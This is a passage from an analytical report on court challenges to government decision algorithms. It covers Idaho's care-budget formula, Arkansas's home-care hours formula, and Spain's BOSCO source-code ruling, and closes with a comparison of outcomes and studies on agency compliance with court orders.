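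- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

Winmill let the department keep using the formula in the meantime, though the injunction still protected people from cuts. He did so even though he had concluded that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and therefore violated due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to correct the tool, and he thought one they agreed on would be far better than one the court imposed.

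The participants lost some of their arguments. Winmill rejected the claim that the budget limits were discriminatory in themselves, noting that every state entitlement has such limits. He also refused to rule that every budget cut put people at serious risk of having to enter an institution, because the risk depended on the person. A state with a reliable formula and a fair appeals process could therefore still reduce someone's care.

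The two sides settled the trade-secret question separately. A declaratory judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gives participants the right to inspect and copy the department's past, present and future methods for setting budgets. The right covers software, spreadsheets, studies, data and the manuals for training assessors. The public can also see the budget-setting methods. The claimants in the SyRI case obtained less, since the Dutch court left the risk model secret.

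### The settlement and its deadlines

Six months after the ruling, the parties agreed on how to carry it out, and Winmill approved the class action settlement in January 2017. The department promised to develop a new budget tool with an outside consultant and advice from participants. The settlement also provided for a clearer notice explaining any budget change, free training on appeals, and a written definition of "health and safety". National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* adds that participants could copy all of their SIB-R material, including the assessor's scoring book.

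Existing budgets would stay in place until the new tool was ready. This made the wait tolerable for participants, who would otherwise have been subject to the faulty formula, and it meant that a delay would not create an emergency for either side.

The settlement set a goal of finishing the new tool in 24 months. If the department had not finished after 36 months, the plaintiffs could ask the court to set a deadline. Both sides asked for one in 2020. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the department had proposed January 2023 and the plaintiffs had proposed 120 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. The department later asked for January 2024. In December 2020, Winmill chose June 2022.

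The department missed that date as well. It had chosen to base the new budgets on a new questionnaire, the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A). By May 2022 the department believed it was nearly ready to introduce the questionnaire, but two disputes then stopped the work.

The first concerned pandemic aid. Idaho had accepted extra federal Medicaid money on condition that it kept up its own spending on home care. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the department it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side during this period. The department decided two assessments would burden participants too much and postponed the new one until after March 2024. The plaintiffs replied that federal officials would have accepted the new tool if people received the higher of the two budgets, and that the state's contractor had enough staff for both assessments.

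The second dispute was also about secrecy. In 2021, the participants' lawyers asked for the SIS-A user's manual. The department was willing to share it, but the association that publishes the questionnaire refused.

### A second secret assessment

In August 2023, a federal judge ruled for the participants, concluding that setting budgets with the SIS-A while hiding its manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process" (quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's notice to class members, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025).

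The ruling did not order anyone to publish the manual. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) describes several options that Judge Dale left open. The parties and the publisher could agree to disclose the manual, or information from it, when someone questioned how an assessor had used the questionnaire. If they could not agree, the department could provide participants with independent assessors who had access to the manual and could testify at a hearing. It could also find a questionnaire whose publisher did not keep such information secret.

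The department asked the court to reconsider and lost in March 2024. The publisher then refused to work with Idaho any longer, and the state had to start again with a different assessment, as the department had repeatedly warned.

The participants needed the right they had won, because it is hard to appeal a score without the scoring instructions. But winning it added years to the delay. A working group that included their own lawyers had evaluated the SIS-A before the department chose it, and apparently nobody asked then whether the manual could be disclosed. Italy's 2023 procurement code is meant to prevent this problem for the software it covers.

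### Contempt with a small penalty

The participants asked the court to hold the department in contempt. The department first argued that no court order required it to follow the settlement. The parties had drafted an order that incorporated the settlement, and Judge Winmill had approved the agreement at a hearing in January 2017, but he then forgot to sign the draft. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) corrects the mistake by entering the order retroactively. Winmill added that later orders, including the 2022 deadline, would have been enough anyway.

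On 31 March 2025, Winmill found the department in contempt. To avoid that, it had to show either that compliance had been impossible or that it had taken all reasonable steps and fallen only slightly short. He called the second defence a close call. He did not blame the department for choosing the SIS-A, since nobody had foreseen the trouble with the manual. But he faulted it for postponing the new tool without even asking the court for more time, and for not looking for money to run both assessments. The department also blamed the plaintiffs for rejecting its plans for testing and for appeal representatives, but it could have asked the court to approve those plans.

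The plaintiffs wanted the court to change how the department set budgets during the wait. Under their proposal, the department would base each person's budget on the cost of their approved services and use the formula only for people who asked for it. The department said that this would need federal and legislative approval, could lead to waiting lists and spending caps, and would take as much work as introducing a new tool. Winmill agreed that the change would cause further delay and refused to order it.

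The only sanction required the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers to monitor the settlement for one more year. Such mild sanctions are common in the United States, where Parrillo found that courts seldom enforce penalties against federal agencies. Winmill also had a practical reason for restraint. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

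The court had already appointed Ruby Moore, who runs a disability rights organisation in Georgia, as special master in November 2024. A special master is an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. Moore's task was to help the parties find an assessment that participants could understand.

### What was in force in 2026

The department did not introduce the new tool in 2025 either. That September, it invited participants to online meetings about how it would select an assessment. In January 2026, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) said that the department had gone "back to square one" and was still trying to identify a new model.

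The smaller reforms have fared better. The table draws on the contempt ruling and the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The department's page still describes the abandoned SIS-A as the coming assessment, so other details there may also be out of date.

| Promise | Position |
|---|---|
| A new budget tool | Not delivered. The first goal was 2019 and the court's deadline was June 2022 |
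| Regular testing of the tool | The parties had not agreed on a plan by March 2025 |
| Protection from cuts in the meantime | Budgets stay at the highest level a person has received since July 2011 |
| A definition of "health and safety" | Published, with forms for requesting more money |
| Help with appeals | The department pays and trains people to help, but the parties had not agreed on its full plan by March 2025 |
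| Access to assessments | Participants can request their full SIB-R booklet |

The interim protection has therefore done more for participants than the promised redesign. It has kept the 2011 cuts from taking effect for more than a decade. But it sets only how much a person can spend, and that money helps only if someone will provide the care.

That became less certain in 2026. In 2022, Idaho had approved higher payments to companies that provide daily help at home, partly to fund services connected with the settlement. The state budget document suggested that the money for those services was "no longer relevant" because the new model had not materialised. According to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026), the legislature cut the payments by $21.8 million from July 2026. Together with a cut the year before, this lowered providers' rates by 10%.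 Supporters of the bill said the rates would still be 33% higher than four years earlier. The owner of one care company said any further cuts would probably force it to close.

The delay in carrying out the settlement gave lawmakers a reason to withdraw some of the money meant for it. The court had protected individual budgets from the old formula, but the legislature cut payments through an ordinary budget decision.

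### The Arkansas formula

In Arkansas, nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing the state would pay for. In January 2016, the state merged two Medicaid programs into ARChoices and introduced a formula to set those hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved the new program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to allocate the hours.

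Arkansas used a method called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, which sorted people into groups with similar needs and assigned each group a fixed number of hours. It relied on answers to an assessment, ArPath, that the department had previously used only to decide who was eligible. Idaho's formula set a sum of money that people could divide between services, whereas the Arkansas method directly determined how long a carer could stay.

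Grouping can make decisions more consistent, because the formula always gives the same result for the same answers, while two nurses might give the same person different hours. But the formula also gives the same hours to people whose needs differ in ways the questions do not capture. Someone who falls just short of the next group may lose many hours because of one answer.

The switch sharply reduced some people's hours. In *Order*, federal judge Marshall described cuts affecting Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others brought a separate case in state court with help from Legal Aid of Arkansas. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That average covers only seven people who had reason to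 sue, so it can't be generalized to everyone in the program.

The plaintiffs mainly argued that the department had not properly announced the change from nurses to an algorithm. In Arkansas, as in other American states, an agency that wants to make a general rule must first tell the public what it proposes and allow time for comments. The state court thought the plaintiffs were likely to win, so it issued a temporary order in their favour, and the state's supreme court upheld the order in 2017.

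### The emergency rule

The department was still using RUGs after the temporary order, when Judge Wendell Griffen decided the case on 14 May 2018. Griffen agreed that the department had given inadequate public notice and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules for it. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were affected.

Within days, the department proposed an emergency rule that restored the algorithm, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The State of Arkansas' *Arkansas Administrative Rules* lists a filing on RUGs dated 18 May, four days after the injunction.

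The following Monday, Griffen again ordered the department to stop. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that he also told the department's lawyers to explain at a hearing why it should not be held in contempt. Griffen then suspended the emergency rule and found the department in contempt, according to the Associated Press (2018).

Arkansas law allows some rules to take effect in an emergency without the usual notice, which gave the department an argument. But the judge had just ruled against the department for failing to consult the public, and it responded with an emergency rule that again skipped consultation. If that had been enough, any agency that lost in court for failing to consult the public could have avoided doing so by declaring an emergency.

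### How the Arkansas case ended

The department appealed in June 2018 and, while the appeal was pending, adopted a new rule through the rule-making procedure. The lower court found that the department had followed the procedure properly and lifted the injunction. On 11 April 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, because there was no longer an injunction to challenge.

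The Arkansas agency wanted a ruling, unlike the government in the Robodebt litigation, which gave way to avoid one. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) explains that the department asked the state's highest court to decide the appeal anyway, arguing that the question could come up again and mattered to the public. The court refused, so it never decided whether the department had adopted the original rule unlawfully.

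The department complied with Griffen's order only after the judge found it in contempt. The injunction lasted less than a year and never prohibited the algorithm itself, so it left the department free to put the same formula into a properly adopted rule. The lower court's review of how the department adopted the new rule did not settle whether recipients got enough hours of care.

### How far better paperwork could save a formula

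Rule-making procedure gives everyone a chance to object to a formula before an agency adopts it. Due process protects a particular person when the agency applies the formula, by requiring reasons and a hearing. Judges can enforce both more easily than a right to a certain amount of care, because enforcing that right would require them to decide medical and budget questions that legislatures usually leave to agencies.

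A breach of rule-making procedure is the easier of the two to repair, since the agency can consult and then adopt the same formula. Consultation may still change the agency's mind, or at least reveal mistakes. But the people affected in Arkansas had no guarantee that their comments would lead the department to give them more hours.

The early Idaho orders had a similar weakness. The 2012 injunction allowed the department to reduce services once it had sent an approved notice and offered a hearing. If the department's first draft notice had given proper reasons, many of the 2011 cuts might have gone ahead. The court rejected three drafts in four years, and by the third it had also examined the formula.

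The 2016 Idaho ruling treated accuracy as part of due process, so the department had to improve the budget calculation as well as the explanation. A clear letter would not help someone whose budget came from an untested formula built on bad data. Griffen's injunction in Arkansas did not require the state to test whether its algorithm gave people the right number of hours.

Both states had reasons to want a formula. A public program has a limited budget, and dividing it by a known rule is fairer than leaving it to the judgment of whichever official handles the case. Idaho's average Medicaid enrolment rose from about 185,000 in 2008 to almost 229,000 in 2012, according to Boise State Public Radio. Home care can also cost less than a place in an institution, so a state that controls home-care costs may be able to offer it to more people.

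These arguments justify using a formula, but not a bad one. Idaho's tool applied the same amounts to everyone, yet the department's staff expected it to fail up to 15% of participants. The savings from a cut may also disappear if people get too little help and become ill or have to move into an institution. Winmill did not demand perfection and left the state free to set limits, but the department could not save money through errors that participants had no realistic way to discover or correct.

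## Spain's electricity-discount software and the order to disclose source code

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to check whether households qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for customers the law classes as vulnerable. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the government had to give BOSCO's source code to Civio, a non-profit newsroom that campaigns for transparency. Civio had asked for the code in 2018 and was still waiting for it at the end of 2025. Disclosure was Civio's whole claim, whereas teachers in Italy and care recipients in Idaho had sought it to help them win something else.

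### How BOSCO refused eligible people

Customers apply to their electricity supplier for the discount. The supplier consults BOSCO, which belongs to the Ministry for the Ecological Transition and is connected to tax and social security databases. According to the ministry's guidance for applicants, *Preguntas frecuentes*, the discount is normally 35% for vulnerable customers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. A temporary measure raises the lower rate to 42.5% until the end of 2026.

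In 2019 Civio revealed that errors in BOSCO had kept eligible people from getting the discount (Civio, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*). Refusals came without reasons, so applicants could not easily tell whether theirs was a mistake.

To see how such a fault can arise, suppose a household qualifies if its income is below €12,000 a year, or below €18,000 if a member has a disability. A family with a disabled child earns €15,000 and applies.

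1. The program retrieves the family's income from the tax records.
2. It compares the €15,000 with the ordinary limit of €12,000 and finds the income too high.
3. It returns a refusal and stops, without checking whether anyone in the household has a disability.

The supplier passes on the refusal. The program repeats this mistake for every family in that position, whereas a clerk might make it only once.

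The number of people BOSCO wrongly refused is unknown. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might have qualified were receiving the discount. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the shortfall on the complicated procedure and the unexplained refusals as well as the software.

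### The request and the refusals

Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specifications, test results and source code, and any other documents explaining how it worked, according to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*. The ministry did not answer. In November 2018 Civio complained to Spain's Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews refusals of public information.

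| Date | Body | Decision on the source code | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Transparency council | Refused, though it granted the other items | Intellectual property |
| December 2021 | Central administrative court | Refused | Intellectual property, personal data and security |
| April 2024 | National Court | Refused | The same, with emphasis on a government security report |
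| September 2025 | Supreme Court | Granted | The state had raised only general risks |

After Civio won access to documents in 2019, the ministry supplied a functional analysis, which describes what a program should do, and a set of use cases. Outsiders can use documents like these to check whether the intended rules match the law, but not to find mistakes programmers made when turning a correct description into code.

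The state's first objection was that it owned the code. The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reproduces the National Court's reasoning in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). Under Spanish legislation, public bodies can hold intellectual property in software that their staff write or that they commission, and the National Court saw no reason to give such software less protection.

The state's second objection in court, which the transparency council had already rejected, was that disclosing the code would weaken security. An IT official at the industry ministry, whose department ran BOSCO for the Ministry for the Ecological Transition, warned that attackers could study the code for a flaw nobody else knew about. The ministry might not notice the attack and would have no patch ready. Intruders could read or change applicants' records, which included their income, any disability and whether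 they were victims of gender violence. They might also try to reach other databases or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A second expert, from the National Cryptologic Centre, argued that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities.

The National Court found the official's report conclusive, noting that Civio could have offered its own expert evidence. It also accepted the state's argument that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure. A court could still decide whether the resulting decision was lawful, whatever software officials used.

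That argument is weaker than it looks. El Derecho explains that BOSCO's answer is a preparatory step, and the final act is the private supplier's decision whether to include the discount in the bill. A customer who wants to challenge a refusal would have to rely on consumer law, and would be disputing a government program's answer with a private company without knowing the reason for it.

### How the Supreme Court answered

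The Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to decide whether the state should provide the code, as Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports. The transparency council then stopped defending its refusal, which left only the government's lawyers to oppose Civio.

Civio (2025) quotes the court's reasoning at length. On intellectual property, the judges found that the state had pointed to a "mere risk of potential harm" without explaining how disclosure would hurt it. They considered intellectual property protection weaker when a public body owns the program, and weaker still when the program is not for sale.

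The judges accepted that disclosing source code can create security risks, but said developers can generally foresee these risks and design the software to withstand them. They found that the lower courts had accepted the experts' warnings without questioning them or weighing them against the public interest. If the mere possibility of an attack were enough, the judges reasoned, the state could refuse every request for source code. They added that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses and lead to quicker repairs, citing Spain's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, Radar Covid.

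They also separated the program from the information it processes. Civio could read the rules for granting the discount without seeing any applicant's records.

Several features of BOSCO increased the public interest in disclosure. It automatically determined who received a benefit and gave no reasons. One error could affect thousands of people, which the court called a "multiplier effect". Spain also had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

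The court's answer on security depends heavily on the burden of proof. It required the state to identify a particular danger, but the state had offered general ones. The court called the benefits of openness "equally hypothetical", so it did not establish that publishing BOSCO's code would make the system safer. A ministry that could identify a specific weakness would have a stronger case for withholding the affected lines, at least until it had repaired them.

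### What the court ordered

In its appeal, Civio asked the Supreme Court to declare its right to the information it had requested. Failing that, it asked for only the part of the code that made the decision, so that it could check whether the program contained the legal criteria. This would have been a sensible compromise if the court had taken the security risk more seriously, because the code that applies the eligibility rules can be separated from the code that connects to other databases.

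The court upheld the appeal without needing the compromise, and according to Civio the ruling covers the complete code. A Madrid city council paper (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025) says the judgment declares a right of access, while *El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025) says it obliges the state to give Civio that access. The two descriptions are compatible, since the right is of no use until the ministry hands over the code.

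The court did not decide whether BOSCO applied the law correctly. It did not reopen past refusals or award compensation, and Civio had not asked it to. A household that BOSCO wrongly refused would still have to pursue its own claim, though the code might help prove it.

The ruling's reasoning will help in many other cases where a public body's software affects citizens, but it does not create an automatic right to disclosure, because judges must still weigh the specific risks. Civio went further, announcing that the ruling applied to any such program. BOSCO was a favourable case for disclosure because the state owned the software and used it to make decisions automatically. A company that licenses its software to several governments could show a more concrete commercial loss.

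### Waiting for the code

The ministry had not delivered the code by the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment. In its 2025 management report, Civio listed getting the ruling enforced, including delivery of the accompanying documentation, as a goal for 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry has since complied. Civio's page on the case lists no events after the judgment.

Delay of this kind is common in Spain. Civio documented 324 transparency rulings from 2015 to March 2025 that central government bodies had not followed, and 942 that regional and local bodies had not. Civio argues that the right of access means little when ignoring it has no consequences.

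The ministry could deliver code without fully complying with the order. In Italy, the teachers' union that won access in 2017 received code with missing lines. Civio would also need to know which version it had. The 2018 code could help explain old refusals, while the current code would show whether the program handles today's applications correctly. An examiner could check that a copy matches the program in use by running the same test applications through both and comparing the results.

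### What source code can and cannot show

Source code is the instructions that programmers write. How much it reveals depends on whether it contains the rule for making decisions.

Quintana Carretero, the Supreme Court judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, contrasts rule-based systems with machine-learning systems in a later paper, *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*. Machine-learning systems derive their predictions from examples, usually historical records, so the quality of those records matters a great deal.

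When a program applies a fixed rule, as in the invented discount example, an examiner can determine from the code whether the program follows the law. The examiner lists the legal conditions, finds the instruction for each one and checks the order in which the program applies them. A competent reader would notice the missing disability check. The examiner can then run the program on borderline cases, such as a family earning €1 less than the limit, to catch mistakes that are hard to see in the code.

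Correct code can still give a wrong answer if its input data is wrong. BOSCO might refuse a family because a database still lists an old income, and the source code would not reveal the error. The code also does not show how many people BOSCO has refused. Counting refusals requires records of past decisions, which contain personal data, so an authority would have to anonymise them before disclosure.

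With a learned model, the instructions may reveal very little. Training produces numbers, called parameters, that determine how much weight the model gives to each piece of information, and developers can store them in a separate file. Suppose a job centre uses this simple formula to rank people for a vacancy:

score = *a* × years of experience + *b* × age

Ana is 30 and has 5 years of experience. Luis is 55 and has 10. Both rows of the table use the same code, but their different parameters reverse the ranking.

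| Parameters | Ana's score | Luis's score | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0 | 10 | 20 | Luis |
| *a* = 2, *b* = −0.5 | −5 | −7.5 | Ana |

Someone who received only the formula could see that age might matter, but would need the parameters to tell whether it helped or harmed Luis. The training data might explain the result, for example by showing that employers had often rejected older applicants. Test results would show how the model's errors differ between age groups.

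A reader can understand the parameters of the electricity-discount software at a glance. A large neural network may have millions of parameters or more, and Quintana Carretero notes that it is hard to tell how each piece of data affects its predictions. An examiner learns more about such a network by running it on carefully chosen cases, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the face-recognition software used in South Wales.

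Idaho's care-budget formula lies between these two kinds of system. It was simple enough to print on a page, and participants could see from it how the state had reached their budgets, but not how poor the underlying data were.

Disclosing a machine-learning model may also raise a privacy problem that BOSCO did not. The Supreme Court could separate BOSCO's rules from applicants' records because people had written the rules, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules partly from such records. An authority may therefore have to give researchers supervised access to the training data, or publish a description of it, instead of releasing the data itself.

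A request for "the source code" can be too narrow. SyRI's opponents asked the Dutch court for the risk models, which would have been more informative than the surrounding software, but the court refused. For a machine-learning system, claimants may need the parameters, information about the training data, the test results and a way to run the model. Civio's original request for specifications and test results would suit such a system better than a request for code alone.

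### Attempts to extend the ruling

Ayuntamiento de Madrid traces the idea of access to public algorithms in Spain back to September 2016, when a transparency authority upheld two requests. The Supreme Court's later ruling gave such requests more authority, and campaigners have begun to rely on it in other fields.

The trade union confederation CCOO argues that the ruling should also apply at work. Spanish employment law does not expressly entitle workers' representatives to source code, but the union says employers should give them the code, or something that serves the same function, if documents are not enough to reconstruct how an automated system reaches its decisions or to assess whether it is fair. The representatives would have to keep it confidential. This is the union's interpretation, not a court decision, and it extends a ruling about public information to private companies.

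A case in Galicia, in north-western Spain, may test whether the reasoning applies to models learned from data. The regional government uses an AI system to match unemployed people with job offers. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the government and the regional transparency commission oppose sharing the model, and that Civio has appealed to Galicia's high court.

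Their objections resemble those in the BOSCO case. They cite unspecified security problems and say publication would deprive the government of its "return on investment". Civio considers the security argument already settled by the Supreme Court. That is largely right if the government offers only generalities, but under the 2025 judgment, evidence of a specific danger could still justify secrecy. The investment argument may be harder to answer if the government can show it hoped to sell or license the system, since the Supreme Court gave BOSCO less protection partly because it was not a commercial product. In September 2026 the case was still undecided.

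## How the cases compare, and how typical they are

Each period in the time column below starts when a system began to affect people or when claimants first objected. It ends with the first order or withdrawal that helped them, unless the entry gives another end point.

| System | Remedy sought | Remedy granted | Time to remedy | Order obeyed? | Practice ended? | Redress | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
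| SyRI, Netherlands | Legislation without effect, disclosure, deletion of data | Legislation without effect | 6 years | Yes | Partly | None | Related neighbourhood projects, since dropped |
| Robodebt, Australia | Cancelled debts, refunds, damages | Declaration by consent, then two settlements | 4 years (11 to the second settlement) | Yes, with payments continuing | Yes | Refunds and compensation | None |
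| Teacher placement, Italy | Source code, better posts | Both | Under 1 year (code), 2 years (posts) | Code incomplete, posts a year late | One-off exercise | New posts for some who sued | Other placement software |
| Substitute teachers, Italy | A post | Mixed rulings, then a principle from the top court | 4 years to the top court's ruling | Top court gave no direct order | Yes | Only for those who sue | Revised rule |
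| Exam grades, England | Claims threatened, not filed | None | 4 days | No order | Yes | Higher grades for all affected | Teachers' grades |
| Visa tool, UK | Declaration, temporary ban | None | 3 years | No order | Tool stopped | None known | Redesign promised |
| Facial recognition, South Wales | Ruling that its use was unlawful | Declaration | Under 3 years | Yes | No, use grew | None | Newer software, new rules |
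| Police data platform, Hesse | Law struck down | Deadline for a new law, strict limits until then | 5 years | Yes | No | None | Amended law, same platform |
| Care budgets, Idaho | Restored budgets, reasons, a fair formula | Injunction, disclosure, supervised redesign | Under 1 year (injunction) | Injunction yes, redesign no | Cuts stopped, formula not replaced | Future budgets only | New tool not delivered |
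| Care hours, Arkansas | Halt to the formula | Injunction | Over 1 year | Only after contempt | Ban lasted under a year | None ordered | Properly adopted rule |
| BOSCO, Spain | Source code | Source code | 7 years | Not by the end of 2025 | Program still in use | None | None |

### Obedience without an end to the practice

Governments carried out most of these orders at least in part, but only three of the practices clearly ended: Robodebt, the English exam grades and the Italian rule that passed over substitute teachers. In all three, the government changed course before the ruling that might have forced it to. Australian officials told staff to stop averaging eight days before the consent order. British ministers withdrew the grades before anyone had filed a claim. The Italian ministry rewrote its rule nearly four months before the Court of Cassation ruled, though it had already lost several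 cases in lower courts.

A government that no longer wants a system, or cannot defend it, has good reason to concede early. One that values the system is more likely to litigate to a final judgment and, if it loses, to look for a lawful way to continue. The cases that reach a final judgment are therefore probably the ones in which the system was most likely to survive anyway, so the comparison does not show that threats work better than judgments.

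Governments obeyed court rulings more often than they gave redress to the people affected. Large groups got their money or grades back only in Australia and England, where the authorities had records of what each person had lost. Nobody received anything for being profiled by SyRI or scanned in Cardiff.

### Which orders governments carried out

Orders that named a person or a sum held up well. The Australian government gave up its claim to Deanna Amato's debt, the Bari teachers got suitable posts, and Idaho has protected individual care budgets for more than a decade. Compliance with such orders is easy to check against a bank statement or a staffing list. Idaho also promised a better budget tool, which is much harder to define, and missed its deadlines.

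There are exceptions on both sides. The Spanish Supreme Court named the claimant and the code it was entitled to, but the ministry still had not delivered the code more than three months later. The rulings on SyRI and Hesse rested on broad principles, but both governments complied.

How much work an order requires explains more of these results than how precise the order is. The Dutch state only had to stop using a program, whereas Idaho had to build a new one and depended on a publisher that would not cooperate. But the amount of work does not explain the results in Spain, where handing over code should take little effort, or in Arkansas, where the state first responded to an order to stop by issuing an emergency rule.

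Precise orders also help few people. Australian tribunals cancelled debts one at a time while the department kept raising others, and Italian labour courts moved one teacher per judgment.

### Faults that a government can repair

In Arkansas, South Wales and Hesse, the courts objected to missing rules or a skipped procedure. Once the authorities fixed these defects, the bans or deadlines no longer constrained them. The Dutch parliament could have done the same for SyRI by adding safeguards, but it never did.

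A system is harder to revive if its basic method is wrong. Robodebt treated an annual average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. No notice or hearing could have fixed that, and the scheme has not come back. But a legislature can make even a faulty method lawful, as Australia's parliament did for income apportionment after the government had conceded that the practice was unlawful.

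### Late disclosure and continued scrutiny

Claimants usually learned how a system worked after they most needed to know. SyRI's opponents won without ever seeing its risk model. The Italian teachers' union got an order for the source code within about six months of asking, but by then the ministry had transferred the teachers.

Late disclosure can cost claimants money. The second Robodebt settlement, reached after the Royal Commission uncovered internal records, is worth up to nearly five times as much as the first, although a change of government also helped.

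Continued scrutiny matters most when a court order leaves room for the practice to go on. The Dutch neighbourhood projects continued for several years after the SyRI ruling and declined only after journalists exposed them. Campaigners have been just as persistent in watching how British police use facial recognition, yet its use has grown. The Dutch partners came to doubt that they needed neighbourhood projects at all, whereas the British government is paying for more cameras. Scrutiny seems to work when an authority already has doubts or stands to lose public support. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a practice that lasts for years gives campaigners more time to watch it.

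### Why most cancelled systems never reach a court

These systems are a biased sample of the software governments use, because each attracted lawyers, campaigners or journalists. The size of the bias is unknown, since few public bodies list the systems they run. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers partly for this reason. Their study of 61 systems gives a broader view, though it covers only systems that were paused or cancelled.

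The team collected its material between February and September 2020. It examined 12 systems in detail and interviewed 23 people. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe and 7 in Australia and New Zealand.

Legal action played a part in 19 of the cancellations, but that figure overstates the role of the courts. The researchers counted city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing as legal action, and nine of the 19 cases involved such bans. The other ten make up about one system in six, and one of those involved a formal complaint by an information commissioner.

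Lawsuits mattered more in welfare than in policing. Six of the 19 legal actions concerned welfare systems, and the study lists only 12 cancelled systems in that field. Ten concerned policing and justice, but nearly all of these must have been the council bans. A likely reason for the difference is that people notice when they lose a benefit and can calculate how much they lost, while someone whose face the police have scanned may never find out.

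Outside pressure mattered more once a system was running than the overall figures suggest. Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums that authorities imposed in advance, so there may have been no practice to end. Another 31 were systems already in use, and the researchers attribute 18 of those 31 cancellations to a government review or legal challenge. Seventeen of the 31 involved critical media coverage.

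Many systems outside the table were dropped without a court ruling. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing program it was testing, and decided not to adopt the program. In Australia, the agency that runs disability insurance planned to replace caseworkers' judgments with scores that would assign each person one of 400 template budgets. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that critics called this "robo-planning" and that the agency shelved the proposal in July 2021. The proposal resembled Idaho's formula but was shelved before it could cut anyone's support.

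The study cannot show how often lawsuits fail, because a system that survived a challenge would not be in it. A cancellation also does not always mean the practice ended. The researchers list SyRI as ending in 2020, the year of the judgment, though related projects continued. Newer collections have a similar bias, because *The Fall of an Algorithm* and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* both start from systems that somebody had noticed and opposed.

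### How often American courts punish disobedient agencies

Parrillo's 2018 study is about court orders rather than software, and examines what happens when an American federal agency disobeys one. The research team searched judicial opinions, mostly from after 1945, and the case registers of federal trial courts from about 1990. They found more than 650 opinions in which a judge seriously considered holding an agency in contempt, and more than 1,400 suits in which someone had started contempt proceedings, about one a week. Parrillo also read unpublished filings and interviewed about a dozen experienced lawyers.

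The searches identified only 82 cases in which a court found an agency or official in contempt. The table shows what judges tried to add to those findings and how much of it higher courts left in place.

| Consequence | Cases | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the agency | 13 | 3 |
| Imprisonment of an official, or a credible threat of it | 4 | 3 |
| Fine on an official | 9 | 4 |
| Fine on a government lawyer for misconduct in the case | 7 | 5 |
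| Unfavourable outcome for the agency within the lawsuit | 4 | 4 |
| Disciplinary proceedings against a government lawyer | 2 | 2 |
| No penalty, or only some of the other side's legal costs | 43 | 36 |

More than half of the findings carried no real penalty from the start. The three surviving fines on agencies were tiny, and nobody had appealed them. The largest award of legal costs was about $625,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the Interior Department's annual budget. It went to Native Americans who sued the department in the 1990s over its management of their trust accounts.

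Courts are less reluctant to fine state agencies. They generally conclude that they have the power to do so, and in several important cases the fines forced states to comply. The federal judge in Idaho could therefore probably have imposed a stronger penalty than a year of legal costs.

### Why agencies obey anyway

Parrillo's explanation is shame. Senior officials move among lawyers, legislators, lobbyists and journalists who expect the government to obey the courts, and a contempt finding publicly marks an official as having disobeyed. A 1985 report on the Environmental Protection Agency observed that the agency's senior managers worried a great deal about contempt findings "even though the threat is not real". Judges themselves can be unsure how to carry out the threat. In 2011, shortly after the US drug regulator had complied to avoid a contempt hearing, a judge admitted that he did not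 know exactly how to hold it in contempt.

Parrillo also draws on interviews by the political scientist Robert Hume with about 35 current and former officials. None admitted to disobeying a court outright, and one seemed offended by the question. Officials may not be candid about their own disobedience, but they did acknowledge reading orders narrowly and delaying where the wording allowed it. Several governments in the comparison likewise obeyed the exact terms of an order while the wider practice continued.

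The study leaves out nonacquiescence, in which an agency obeys the ruling in the case it lost but refuses to apply the same reading of the law to other people. Several American agencies do this regularly, and it is not contempt, because the order covers only the original case. The Australian welfare department treated tribunal rulings against Robodebt in much the same way. Counting contempt findings would therefore miss one of the main ways an agency can keep using an algorithm after losing a case.

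### Whether that account still holds

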